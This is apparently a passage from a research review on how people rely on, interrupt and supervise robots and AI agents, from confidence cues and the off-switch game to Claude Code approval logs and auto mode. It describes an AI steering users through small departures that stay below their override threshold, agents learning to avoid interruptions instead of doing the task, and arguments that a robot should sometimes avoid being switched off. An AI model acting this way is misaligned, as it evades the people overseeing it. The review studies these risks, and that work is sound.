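Machines can also influence reliance by giving people accurate information. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) proposes Pred-RC, a method that decides when to show a person how confident an AI is. People may ignore a display that is always on, and a robot that keeps announcing its confidence may annoy them.

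Participants had to type the distorted characters in a series of 60 images, and could hand any image to an AI. The AI read 90 per cent of images correctly in one set, 60 per cent in another and none in two sets it had not been trained on. Reliance here means handing over an image in advance, so there is nothing to interrupt.

For each image, Pred-RC uses a neural network to predict the probability that the person will rely on the AI, with and without the confidence cue. It compares both predictions with the AI's probability of success, and shows the cue if it would narrow the gap between predicted reliance and success by more than a set threshold. In one case, the predicted reliance was 34.9 per cent without the cue and 65.7 per cent with it, and the AI's probability of success was 85.4 per cent. The cue would narrow the gap from 50.5 to 19.7 percentage points, so Pred-RC showed it. The participant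 handed over the image, and the AI read it correctly.

Fukuchi and Yamada trained the network on 151 people who saw cues at random, and it predicted about 82 per cent of their choices. They then tested Pred-RC on 52 others. With random cues, people made worse choices about when to use the AI as the number of cues fell. With Pred-RC, fewer cues made little difference, and the contrast was significant (*p* = 0.007). But the comparison group was the original 151 people, so the researchers did not assign participants to conditions at random.

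Pred-RC penalizes a cue as much for causing too much reliance as for causing too little, so it has no incentive to raise reliance for its own sake. A planner rewarded for reliance alone could use the same predictions to show only high confidence scores.

Matching a person's reliance on the AI to its success rate is not the best target. Participants who typed the characters themselves were right 84 per cent of the time. If the AI has a 70 per cent chance of being right on some image, a person who relies on it 70 per cent of the time will be right in about 74 per cent of such cases, compared with 84 per cent if they never rely on it. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that their method does not account for the person's own ability. This probably mattered little in their experiment, since most of the AI's success probabilities were close to 0 or 100 per cent.

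### Choosing actions the person will not override

An assistant can influence what happens without changing the person's trust, by predicting which actions the person will accept. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) studies *centaurs*, teams of one person and one AI that act as a single decision-maker. The AI proposes each action, and the person either allows it or overrides it, which takes effort *c*.

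In the paper's main example, a person who wants to eat healthily asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The person expects to resist, but once the shop is close they take control and stop there. A detour two steps longer avoids the shop, and the person may allow it because saving two steps isn't worth the effort of an override.

The person's change of mind comes from *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *t* steps away is divided by 1 + *γt*. Suppose *γ* = 1, a doughnut is worth 5, and a vegan meal three steps further on is worth 10. Five steps before the doughnut shop, the discounted values are 0.83 for the doughnut and 1.11 for the meal, so the person prefers the meal. One step before the shop, they are 2.5 and 2, so the person prefers the doughnut.

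The simulated person overrides the car if their own preferred action is better by more than *c*. This is the MILE rule without the random error, and it assumes that the person expects the car to do as they wish from the next step onwards. The car does not know *c* or *γ* and learns both from overrides. For people tempted by doughnuts, the results depended on *c*:

- When *c* was 0.2 or less, the person overrode every attempt to avoid the shop.
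- When *c* was between 0.21 and 0.4, the car tried the shortest route, met an override, and then learned to take the detour.
- Above that, the person let the car drive straight past the shop.

Çelikok and colleagues also simulated a case in which the person's model of the world was right and the AI's was wrong. The AI learned the better policy from the person's overrides, so adapting to a person's objections can also correct the AI.

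Sometimes the AI cannot find an acceptable plan. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that can judge rocks accurately from a distance, but whose operator believes its sensor works only at close range. Repeated measurements would eventually convince the operator, but they could take longer than driving to every rock.

The detour helps because it serves a goal the person chose in advance. But the rule would also allow a detour past a shop that pays the carmaker, as long as each step is worse than the person's preferred action by less than *c*. Because the person judges each step as if the car will behave ideally afterwards, many small departures can add up to a large one without the person overriding the car. The research on interruptions after stalled progress suggests that real supervisors might notice the accumulated loss.

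### Why fewer interruptions can mean worse work

Training a machine to avoid interruptions can fail even when interruptions signal mistakes, as Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. In one simulation, a supervisor stops a spacecraft whenever it descends too fast near the ground. An earlier method, RLIF, gives the craft a reward of −1 for each interruption and 0 otherwise. The craft learned to avoid interruptions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

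The reward cannot distinguish a safe landing from endless hovering, since both score 0. An agent learns more from interruptions when fewer policies avoid them. Only the best policy avoids interruption if the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, but if the supervisor stops only one dangerous action in one situation, a huge number of policies avoid interruption, and many of them are useless.

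Pronovost and colleagues therefore start from an existing policy that already does the task to some extent, and add a penalty for departing from it. Their method, RIFT, maximises

$$\text{average of} \; \sum_t \gamma^t \left[ -\phi(s_t, a_t) - \omega\, D(s_t) \right],$$

where *φ* is the probability of an interruption in state *s* after action *a*, *D* measures how far the new policy's choices differ from the old one's, *ω* sets the weight of that difference, and *γ* discounts later steps. With this objective, the craft learned to land. RIFT did better than RLIF across several tasks, most clearly when interruptions were uninformative and the starting policy was good. When the researchers gave it a starting policy trained only to avoid interruptions, its success rate stayed near 50 per cent. All the supervisors were simulated.

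The shelf robot could also avoid every interruption by asking for help with every object, but then it wouldn't be doing its job. Less obviously, it could reduce interruptions by attempting hard picks when the supervisor is busy, as the MPC policy already does. This leads to more failures if the supervisor would have spotted a real problem by looking.

### The off-switch game

All the shelf-task planners treat an interruption as a loss, because in their models the supervisor's choice is unrelated to whether the pick would have succeeded. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a machine that treats the choice as information.

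A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. It can act at once, which earns *U*; switch itself off, which earns 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims only to maximise value for the person but is uncertain about *U*.

Suppose *U* is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, and the person makes the right decision with probability *q* in either case. Acting at once earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the robot waits, it earns 1 when the action is good and the person allows it, and loses 1 when the action is bad and the person wrongly allows it:

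$$0.6\,q - 0.4\,(1 - q) = q - 0.4.$$

Waiting is better than acting when *q* − 0.4 is more than 0.2, that is, when the person is right more than 60 per cent of the time. If the person is always right, waiting yields 0.6, three times as much as acting.

More generally, if the action is good with probability *g*, acting earns 2*g* − 1 and waiting earns *g* + *q* − 1. The robot should wait if *q* is greater than both *g* and 1 − *g*, that is, if the person is right more often than the robot's best guess. A robot that is 99 per cent sure should defer only to someone who is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

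The same calculation applies to hard picks in the shelf task, where success earns 3 points, failure loses 4 and the robot succeeds 75 per cent of the time. If the supervisor correctly judges each pick with probability *q*, letting them decide whether to interrupt earns an average of 3.25*q* − 1 points. When *q* is above 0.69, this exceeds the 1.25 points from an attempt that nobody can stop. A supervisor who is right 80 per cent of the time lets 65 per cent of picks go ahead and raises the average to 1.6 points. A model that treated the same interruptions as random would give an average of only 0.81. A planner using that model would therefore try to prevent the interruptions, while one that accounted for the supervisor's judgement would keep them.

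In the worked example, the robot's average reward for waiting rises directly with *q*, so the robot gains by helping the person judge better. It gains nothing by persuading them to approve everything, because that would bring the average back to 0.2. This reverses the incentive in Clark's argument. Clark accepts that the argument does not apply to agents that are genuinely uncertain of their objectives, provided their uncertainty is well calibrated and people are rational enough.

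Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. For a fallible person, they assume that the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 \times S - |\mu| \times C.$$

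Here *S* is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, on average, and *C* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty and the person's good judgement favour waiting, while the robot's strong belief and frequent overruling by the person count against it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge.

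In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less helpful, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

### Objections to the off-switch game

The game assumes that the person knows enough to judge the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid being switched off. For example, a robot picking an item may see that the path behind a shelf is clear when the supervisor's camera cannot show it. The supervisor may sensibly stop the robot because most such paths are blocked, so the team does better if the robot gives them no chance to. Garber and colleagues prove that better communication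 never lowers the team's expected payoff, but adding limited communication can make the robot defer less often.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the off-switch game's assumptions about the AI. The AI might not value learning, and then the information in the person's decision would give it no reason to wait. An AI that does value learning might still not be certain that the decision will reveal what the person actually prefers.

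Later versions of the game are meant to be more realistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds a first move in which chance sets the value of the action. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that this version represents an irrational person as someone who picks the worst option, and that its robot never learns what people prefer. In their version, the robot learns from a person's past choices, and the person makes more mistakes when two options are close in value. They confirm that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences. This uncertainty is not sufficient, though, so the result doesn't remove Neth's doubts.

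Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U* in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn about *U* from those sources, and then decide for itself.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) doubts that ordinary preferences can produce the right behaviour. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) responds by treating shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person. It argues that, besides being uncertain, the agent must leave some options unranked and value some outcomes above any amount of others.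 The shutdown command then works as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. The trust-aware planners described above have neither feature, because they add up points and treat an interruption like any other loss of points.

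## Predicting when users will stop web and coding agents

Language-model agents that browse the web or write code take one small action at a time, such as a click, a search or a command, and users can stop them at almost any point. Researchers have far more records of users deciding whether to stop these agents than of people supervising robots. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions, with about 2 million agent actions, from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines data from SWE-chat with another source, for a total of 20,574 sessions. By comparison, the two-level trust model for the shelf task used about 2,300 picks.

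The one-step rule needs the agent's success rate and the points for each outcome. The researchers fixed both in the shelf experiments, but the logs contain neither. In a coding session, a wrong command may be easy to undo or may delete a database, and people can disagree about whether the session succeeded. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate each session's success from 0 to 100. The tasks also vary too much to sort into easy and hard. Most work on these agents therefore tries to predict what the user will do and leaves open how the agent should respond.

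### CowCorpus: 20 people and a web agent

For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using an agent in their own browsers. Each person did ten assigned tasks, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten tasks of their own choice. The agent ran on GPT-4o and highlighted each action before taking it. The user could let it proceed, pause it or take over, and could later hand control back.

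The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 tasks. Participants could try a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so sessions that went badly may be missing.

People stepped in for three main reasons. Some corrected a mistake or freed the agent from a loop. Others did something the agent could not do reliably, such as using a drop-down menu or solving a captcha. The third reason was that the agent had missed a preference, often one the user had never stated. For example, someone might ask for toothpaste and think of the brand only when the agent picks the wrong one. In that case the agent has followed its instructions, and the interruption is weak evidence about the user's trust.

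The researchers measured how often each person stepped in, how many steps they took, how late in the task they took them, and how often they handed control back. A clustering algorithm then sorted people into four styles:

| Style | Steps in | When | Hands control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | – | – |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Seldom |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Sometimes |
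| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Usually |

The four styles usefully describe these 20 participants but may not fit other people, because each group has five members on average.

Before each agent action, the model predicts whether the user will step in, based on the earlier actions, a screenshot, a text outline of the page and the agent's proposed action. The researchers left out the hands-off group because its records contained no interruptions, which makes interruptions more common in the data than they would be among all users. Users stepped in at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set, or 15 per cent.

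### The timing score

A prediction that comes one step early may still be useful, but step accuracy counts it as simply wrong. The researchers therefore added a *Perfect Timing Score*, which they calculate for each real interruption:

$$\text{PTS} = \frac{\sigma\!\left(I - 0.2\sum_i d_i^2\right)}{\sigma(1)}.$$

Here *I* is 1 if the model predicted an interruption at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise. Each *d* is the number of steps between an earlier false alarm and the real interruption, and *σ* is the logistic function. Dividing by *σ*(1), about 0.73, makes the highest possible score 1.

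A correct prediction with no false alarms scores 1. One false alarm two steps earlier lowers the score to 0.75, and one five steps earlier lowers it to 0.02. Because the distance is squared, a false alarm long before the interruption lowers the score much more than one just before it. A false alarm after the last interruption does not affect the score.

The printed formula does not match the published results. A model that never predicts an interruption has *I* = 0 and no false alarms, so it should score 0.5/0.73, or 0.68, but the paper reports 0. The researchers presumably set such misses to zero under a rule that is missing from the formula.

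### How well the models predicted interruptions

The researchers tested three commercial models and two open ones, Gemma and LLaVA, and then trained the open models further (*fine-tuning*) on CowCorpus. The F1 score in the table combines the share of predicted interruptions that happened with the share of actual interruptions that the model predicted.

| Model | Step accuracy | F1 on interruptions | Timing score |
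|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict an interruption | 0.147 | 0.257 | 0.151 |
| Never predict one | 0.853 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.681 | 0.231 | 0.293 |
| GPT-4o | 0.741 | 0.198 | 0.147 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.681 | 0.286 | 0.262 |
| Gemma 27B, before fine-tuning | 0.239 | 0.264 | 0.187 |
| LLaVA 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.183 | 0 | 0.017 |
| Gemma 27B, fine-tuned | 0.853 | 0.302 | 0.303 |
| LLaVA 8B, fine-tuned | 0.817 | 0.296 | 0.201 |

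The best fine-tuned model has the same step accuracy as a baseline that never predicts an interruption, because its correct flags and false alarms were equal in number. It flagged 16 steps, and users interrupted at 8 of them. It missed the other 29 interruptions.

The paper reports that fine-tuning improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, meaning percentage points. Gemma rose from 23.9 to 85.3 per cent and LLaVA from 18.3 to 81.7. Both models were very inaccurate before fine-tuning. Gemma, for instance, predicted an interruption at about 222 of the 251 steps. Replacing either original model with a rule that never predicts an interruption would have improved accuracy by at least as much as fine-tuning did.

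The paper also concludes that specialised training beats larger models, but the evidence is weak. Fine-tuned Gemma scored 0.303 on timing and Claude scored 0.293, a tiny difference for a test with 37 interruptions. Gemini had a higher F1 score than Gemma, 0.318, when it was given two examples and allowed to reason before answering. It caught 21 of the 37 interruptions but also raised 74 false alarms.

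The best model depends on payoffs that nobody has measured. Suppose an unnecessary question takes 1 unit of the user's effort and a correctly predicted interruption saves *g* units. Over the test set, the net saving is then 8*g* − 8 units for fine-tuned Gemma, 21*g* − 74 for Gemini with examples and reasoning, and 37*g* − 214 for asking at every step. Never asking is best if *g* is below 1, Gemma if it is between 1 and about 5, Gemini if it is between about 5 and about 9, and asking at every step if it is higher.

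The researchers also trained a separate version of LLaVA for each style except hands-off. Each version generally did best on its own style, but the hands-on version did better than the takeover version on the takeover group, probably because the takeover data contained only 11 interruptions.

### The agent that asks when it expects an interruption

The researchers then built the predictor into the browser agent to make PlowPilot, which pauses for the user only when it predicts that an interruption is likely. Sixteen people used PlowPilot and answered six questions on a 7-point scale, and their ratings were on average 36.8 per cent higher than those of the original agent. One question was whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent, and the average answer rose from 4.05 to 5.25.

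The comparison was not randomised. The ratings of the original agent came from the 20 people in the first study. All 20 were invited back for the second study, but only four accepted, and people who had liked the agent may have been more willing to return. The other 12 participants in the second study were new and never used the original agent. The researchers justify pooling the returning and new participants by reporting that the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, but with only four people in one group, the test could have missed a large difference. For two of the six questions, they report only that *p* was above 0.01, which suggests that it was below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

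Even if the improvement is real, it may have occurred because people liked not having to watch every step, rather than because PlowPilot predicted well. Comparing PlowPilot with an agent that paused equally often but at random moments would show how much the predictor contributed.

### Later work with newer models

The models in the CowCorpus test date from 2024 and 2025. Stronger models may do better, but no model can determine a user's unstated preferences from a screenshot.

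More recent work simulates users instead of predicting single interruptions. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) turns a recorded coding session into a list of what the user wanted, what they would accept and what led them to make each request. A language model (GPT-5.6 Luna) then plays that user with a different coding agent. Its replies scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real user's, and the score fell to 44.9 when it had to write three replies in a row.

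A simulated user should also react differently to a better agent. Kim and colleagues tested this with one agent that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and one that avoided them. The second agent did better in 52 tasks and worse in 23, measured by goals met and how many messages the user had to send. But in about half of the simulated sessions, the simulated user asked for extra work that the real user never requested. These simulations cover only what a user says after the agent has finished a turn, so they cannot predict when someone will stop it midway. The benchmark in *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cannot predict this either, because it inserts interruptions at a preset point to test how well web agents adapt.

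### Why approvals and interruptions can rise together

When Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its coding agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve each action by default, though they could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next stop, and experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with about 10 sessions.

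Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt, but once they turn the prompts off, they can only stop an action by interrupting.

This probably explains only part of the rise. If it explained all of it, the interruption rate within each mode would have stayed the same while the mix of modes changed. Assuming that turns divide between the modes as sessions do, the average could then rise from 5 to 9 per cent only if users interrupted about 21 per cent of turns with automatic approval and 1 per cent without it. Such a large gap is possible but seems unlikely.

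Longer turns could produce the same increase even if users' behaviour towards each action did not change. If a user has a 0.5 per cent chance of interrupting each action, they will interrupt about 5 per cent of turns with 10 actions and 9 per cent of turns with 19. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks. The experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start. The data cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the report had averaged about five a day.

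A model with one level of trust cannot represent this pattern, because more automatic approval suggests that trust has risen while more interruptions suggest that it has fallen. The two-level model for the shelf task uses only interruptions, so it would rate many experienced users as less trusting than beginners. A better model would include the approval mode, which the log records, and fit a separate interruption probability for each mode. Trust could then affect both the choice of mode and what the user does within it.

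Many interruptions have little to do with trust. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32 per cent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 per cent, the user had enough help to continue alone, and in 5 per cent, the user had changed their requirements. The shelf-task model counts every interruption as a bad experience, which would be wrong for the last two groups.

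### How often the agent asks, and how often users object

Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while 11 per cent of stops were for approval or confirmation. Asking such questions is a kind of help request, but Claude Code usually hands over a decision rather than the whole task.

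Baumann and colleagues found, by contrast, that users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification. Users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, while Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 per cent. The two studies cover different users and periods, and may count questions differently. A planner should therefore not use either study's interruption rate for its own users.

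Baumann and colleagues found that about 46 per cent of user messages corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished, roughly ten times the rate of interruptions. A language model labelled the messages, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the difference is too large to be a labelling error. A programmer can often let the agent finish, look at the result and undo it, whereas a supervisor in the shelf task has to stop a bad pick before the arm moves. Letting a coding agent carry on is therefore weaker evidence that the user expects it to succeed.

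### The planted dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that *auto mode* would become the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. In this mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, so the user no longer has to approve every action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents data to justify the change, so the company had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

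Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a 93 per cent approval rate for permission prompts. The same person can evidently be much more demanding about plans than about commands, so a single reliance probability per user would be badly wrong for both. Plans are easier to judge than commands, and changing them early saves work later.

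People who approve 97 per cent of commands may still be reading them. If 99 per cent of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent. To find out what people do when a command is dangerous, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research company, to work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

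In total, 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the planted command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Each person saw only one planted error and could not learn to expect more, which avoids a problem described earlier. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and people may be more careful with their own files. The decline during sessions could also have another cause. Unless Anthropic chose the position of each command at random, which the report does not mention, people who reached 50 prompts quickly may have been the ones who read least.

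The comparison with auto mode is also incomplete because the report does not give the number of safe commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. The earlier post gives a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent for an earlier version on Anthropic's internal traffic, which suggests that auto mode is much more selective than such a check. That version also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Simon Willison, a software developer, accepts that people tire of confirming actions but points out that auto mode let 11 per cent of the planted commands through.

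### Approving is different from noticing

These results make it possible to separate the probability that a user approves an action from the probability that they notice a danger. Let *n* be the probability of noticing. Suppose that people who notice a danger always refuse, and that everyone else refuses 3 per cent of prompts, as Claude Code users do in general. Then

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{dangerous}) = n + 0.03\,(1 - n).$$

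The testers' refusal rate of 17 per cent early in a session gives *n* = 0.14, and their later rate of 5 per cent gives *n* = 0.02. After 50 prompts, they refused dangerous commands only slightly more often than ordinary users refuse commands in general.

This decline would not show up in approval logs. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the overall approval rate is 97.0 per cent whether *n* is 0.14 or 0.02, so a model that always predicts approval would be equally accurate in both cases. A low *n* may result from either inattention or a considered decision to rely on the agent.

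The value of a permission prompt to a planner depends on whether users notice dangerous commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 17 per cent of the dangerous ones, prompting stops one dangerous command for about every 5,900 prompts. If they refuse 5 per cent, it stops one for every 20,000. If the prompts themselves cause the decline in refusals, every prompt about a safe command makes later prompts less useful, an effect that the shelf-task models do not include. A planner that looks ahead would then save its prompts for risky actions.

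*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found much higher refusal rates in an experiment where 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of these. The prompts were few and in plain language, and over a third of the actions were questionable, so people had good reason to keep reading. Approval also varied by type of action, with 88 per cent approving an unrequested call to the airport but only 21 per cent approving a public post about their trip.

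Yan also found that people can be less careful even when they see fewer prompts. One group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. Yet they approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that saw every prompt. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected. Assignment to the groups was not fully random, though, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules.

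### Agents that learn from approvals

Some coding agents already use past approvals to decide when to ask the developer. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes one whose predictor resembles the reliance models for robots. The predictor is a logistic function of 13 features of a proposed action, including the size of the change, its security risk, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. The agent adjusts the weights after every decision. Depending on the result, it proceeds silently, proceeds but lists the action in a summary, or stops to ask.

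The test used invented developers. Given a cautious developer's history, Hedwig asked about 6 of 11 actions, including all 4 that a separate language model judged to need a question. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, asked about 2 of those 4. Given a permissive developer's history, Hedwig asked 4 times, though the judge considered none of the questions necessary.

Real approvals would be harder to learn from. If a tired developer approves five changes without reading them, Hedwig will ask less about that part of the code. For this reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. It also recommends distinguishing refusal of one action from refusal of a whole approach. A developer who refuses a command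 because it names the wrong folder may accept it with the right one.

The same caution applies to the predictor in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026), which learns what users would authorise and keeps its predictions consistent between broad and narrow permissions. Accurate predictions would save users effort, but would also reproduce any approvals they gave without reviewing the request.

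### What carries over from the robot models

The mathematical form of the robot models carries over fairly well to web and coding agents. A logistic function can predict whether a user will approve a command as easily as whether a person will rely on a robot's pick, and a planner can still maintain a belief about a hidden state. Approving each command closely matches verified autonomy in competence-aware systems, and watching an agent with automatic approval closely matches supervised autonomy. People have been found to interrupt robots after progress stalls, which is consistent with the interruptions that Anthropic attributes to Claude being slow or stuck.

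The fitted numbers do not carry over to web and coding agents, and neither do some of the assumptions behind them. Researchers would have to measure how much users lose from an unnecessary question, a late correction and a harmful command, since these losses replace the points in the shelf task. They would also need to measure attention. The time a user takes to approve a prompt is easy to record, but a quick approval may come from an expert who has read the command. To test whether approval times predict whether users notice danger, researchers could plant commands and randomly vary the danger and its position.

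Existing logs cannot show whether a question or an interruption improved the outcome. Claude asks more often on complex tasks, so sessions with many questions may go worse even if every question helped. In the shelf experiments that supplied the data for the trust models, the robot asked at random, which removed this problem. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) proposes a similar method for AI agents. At each eligible point, the software records the agent's proposed action, decides at random whether to intervene, and lets the agent continue. Randomising only once per session would not show which moments are worth an intervention, because an intervention also changes the agent's later actions and the later chances to intervene.
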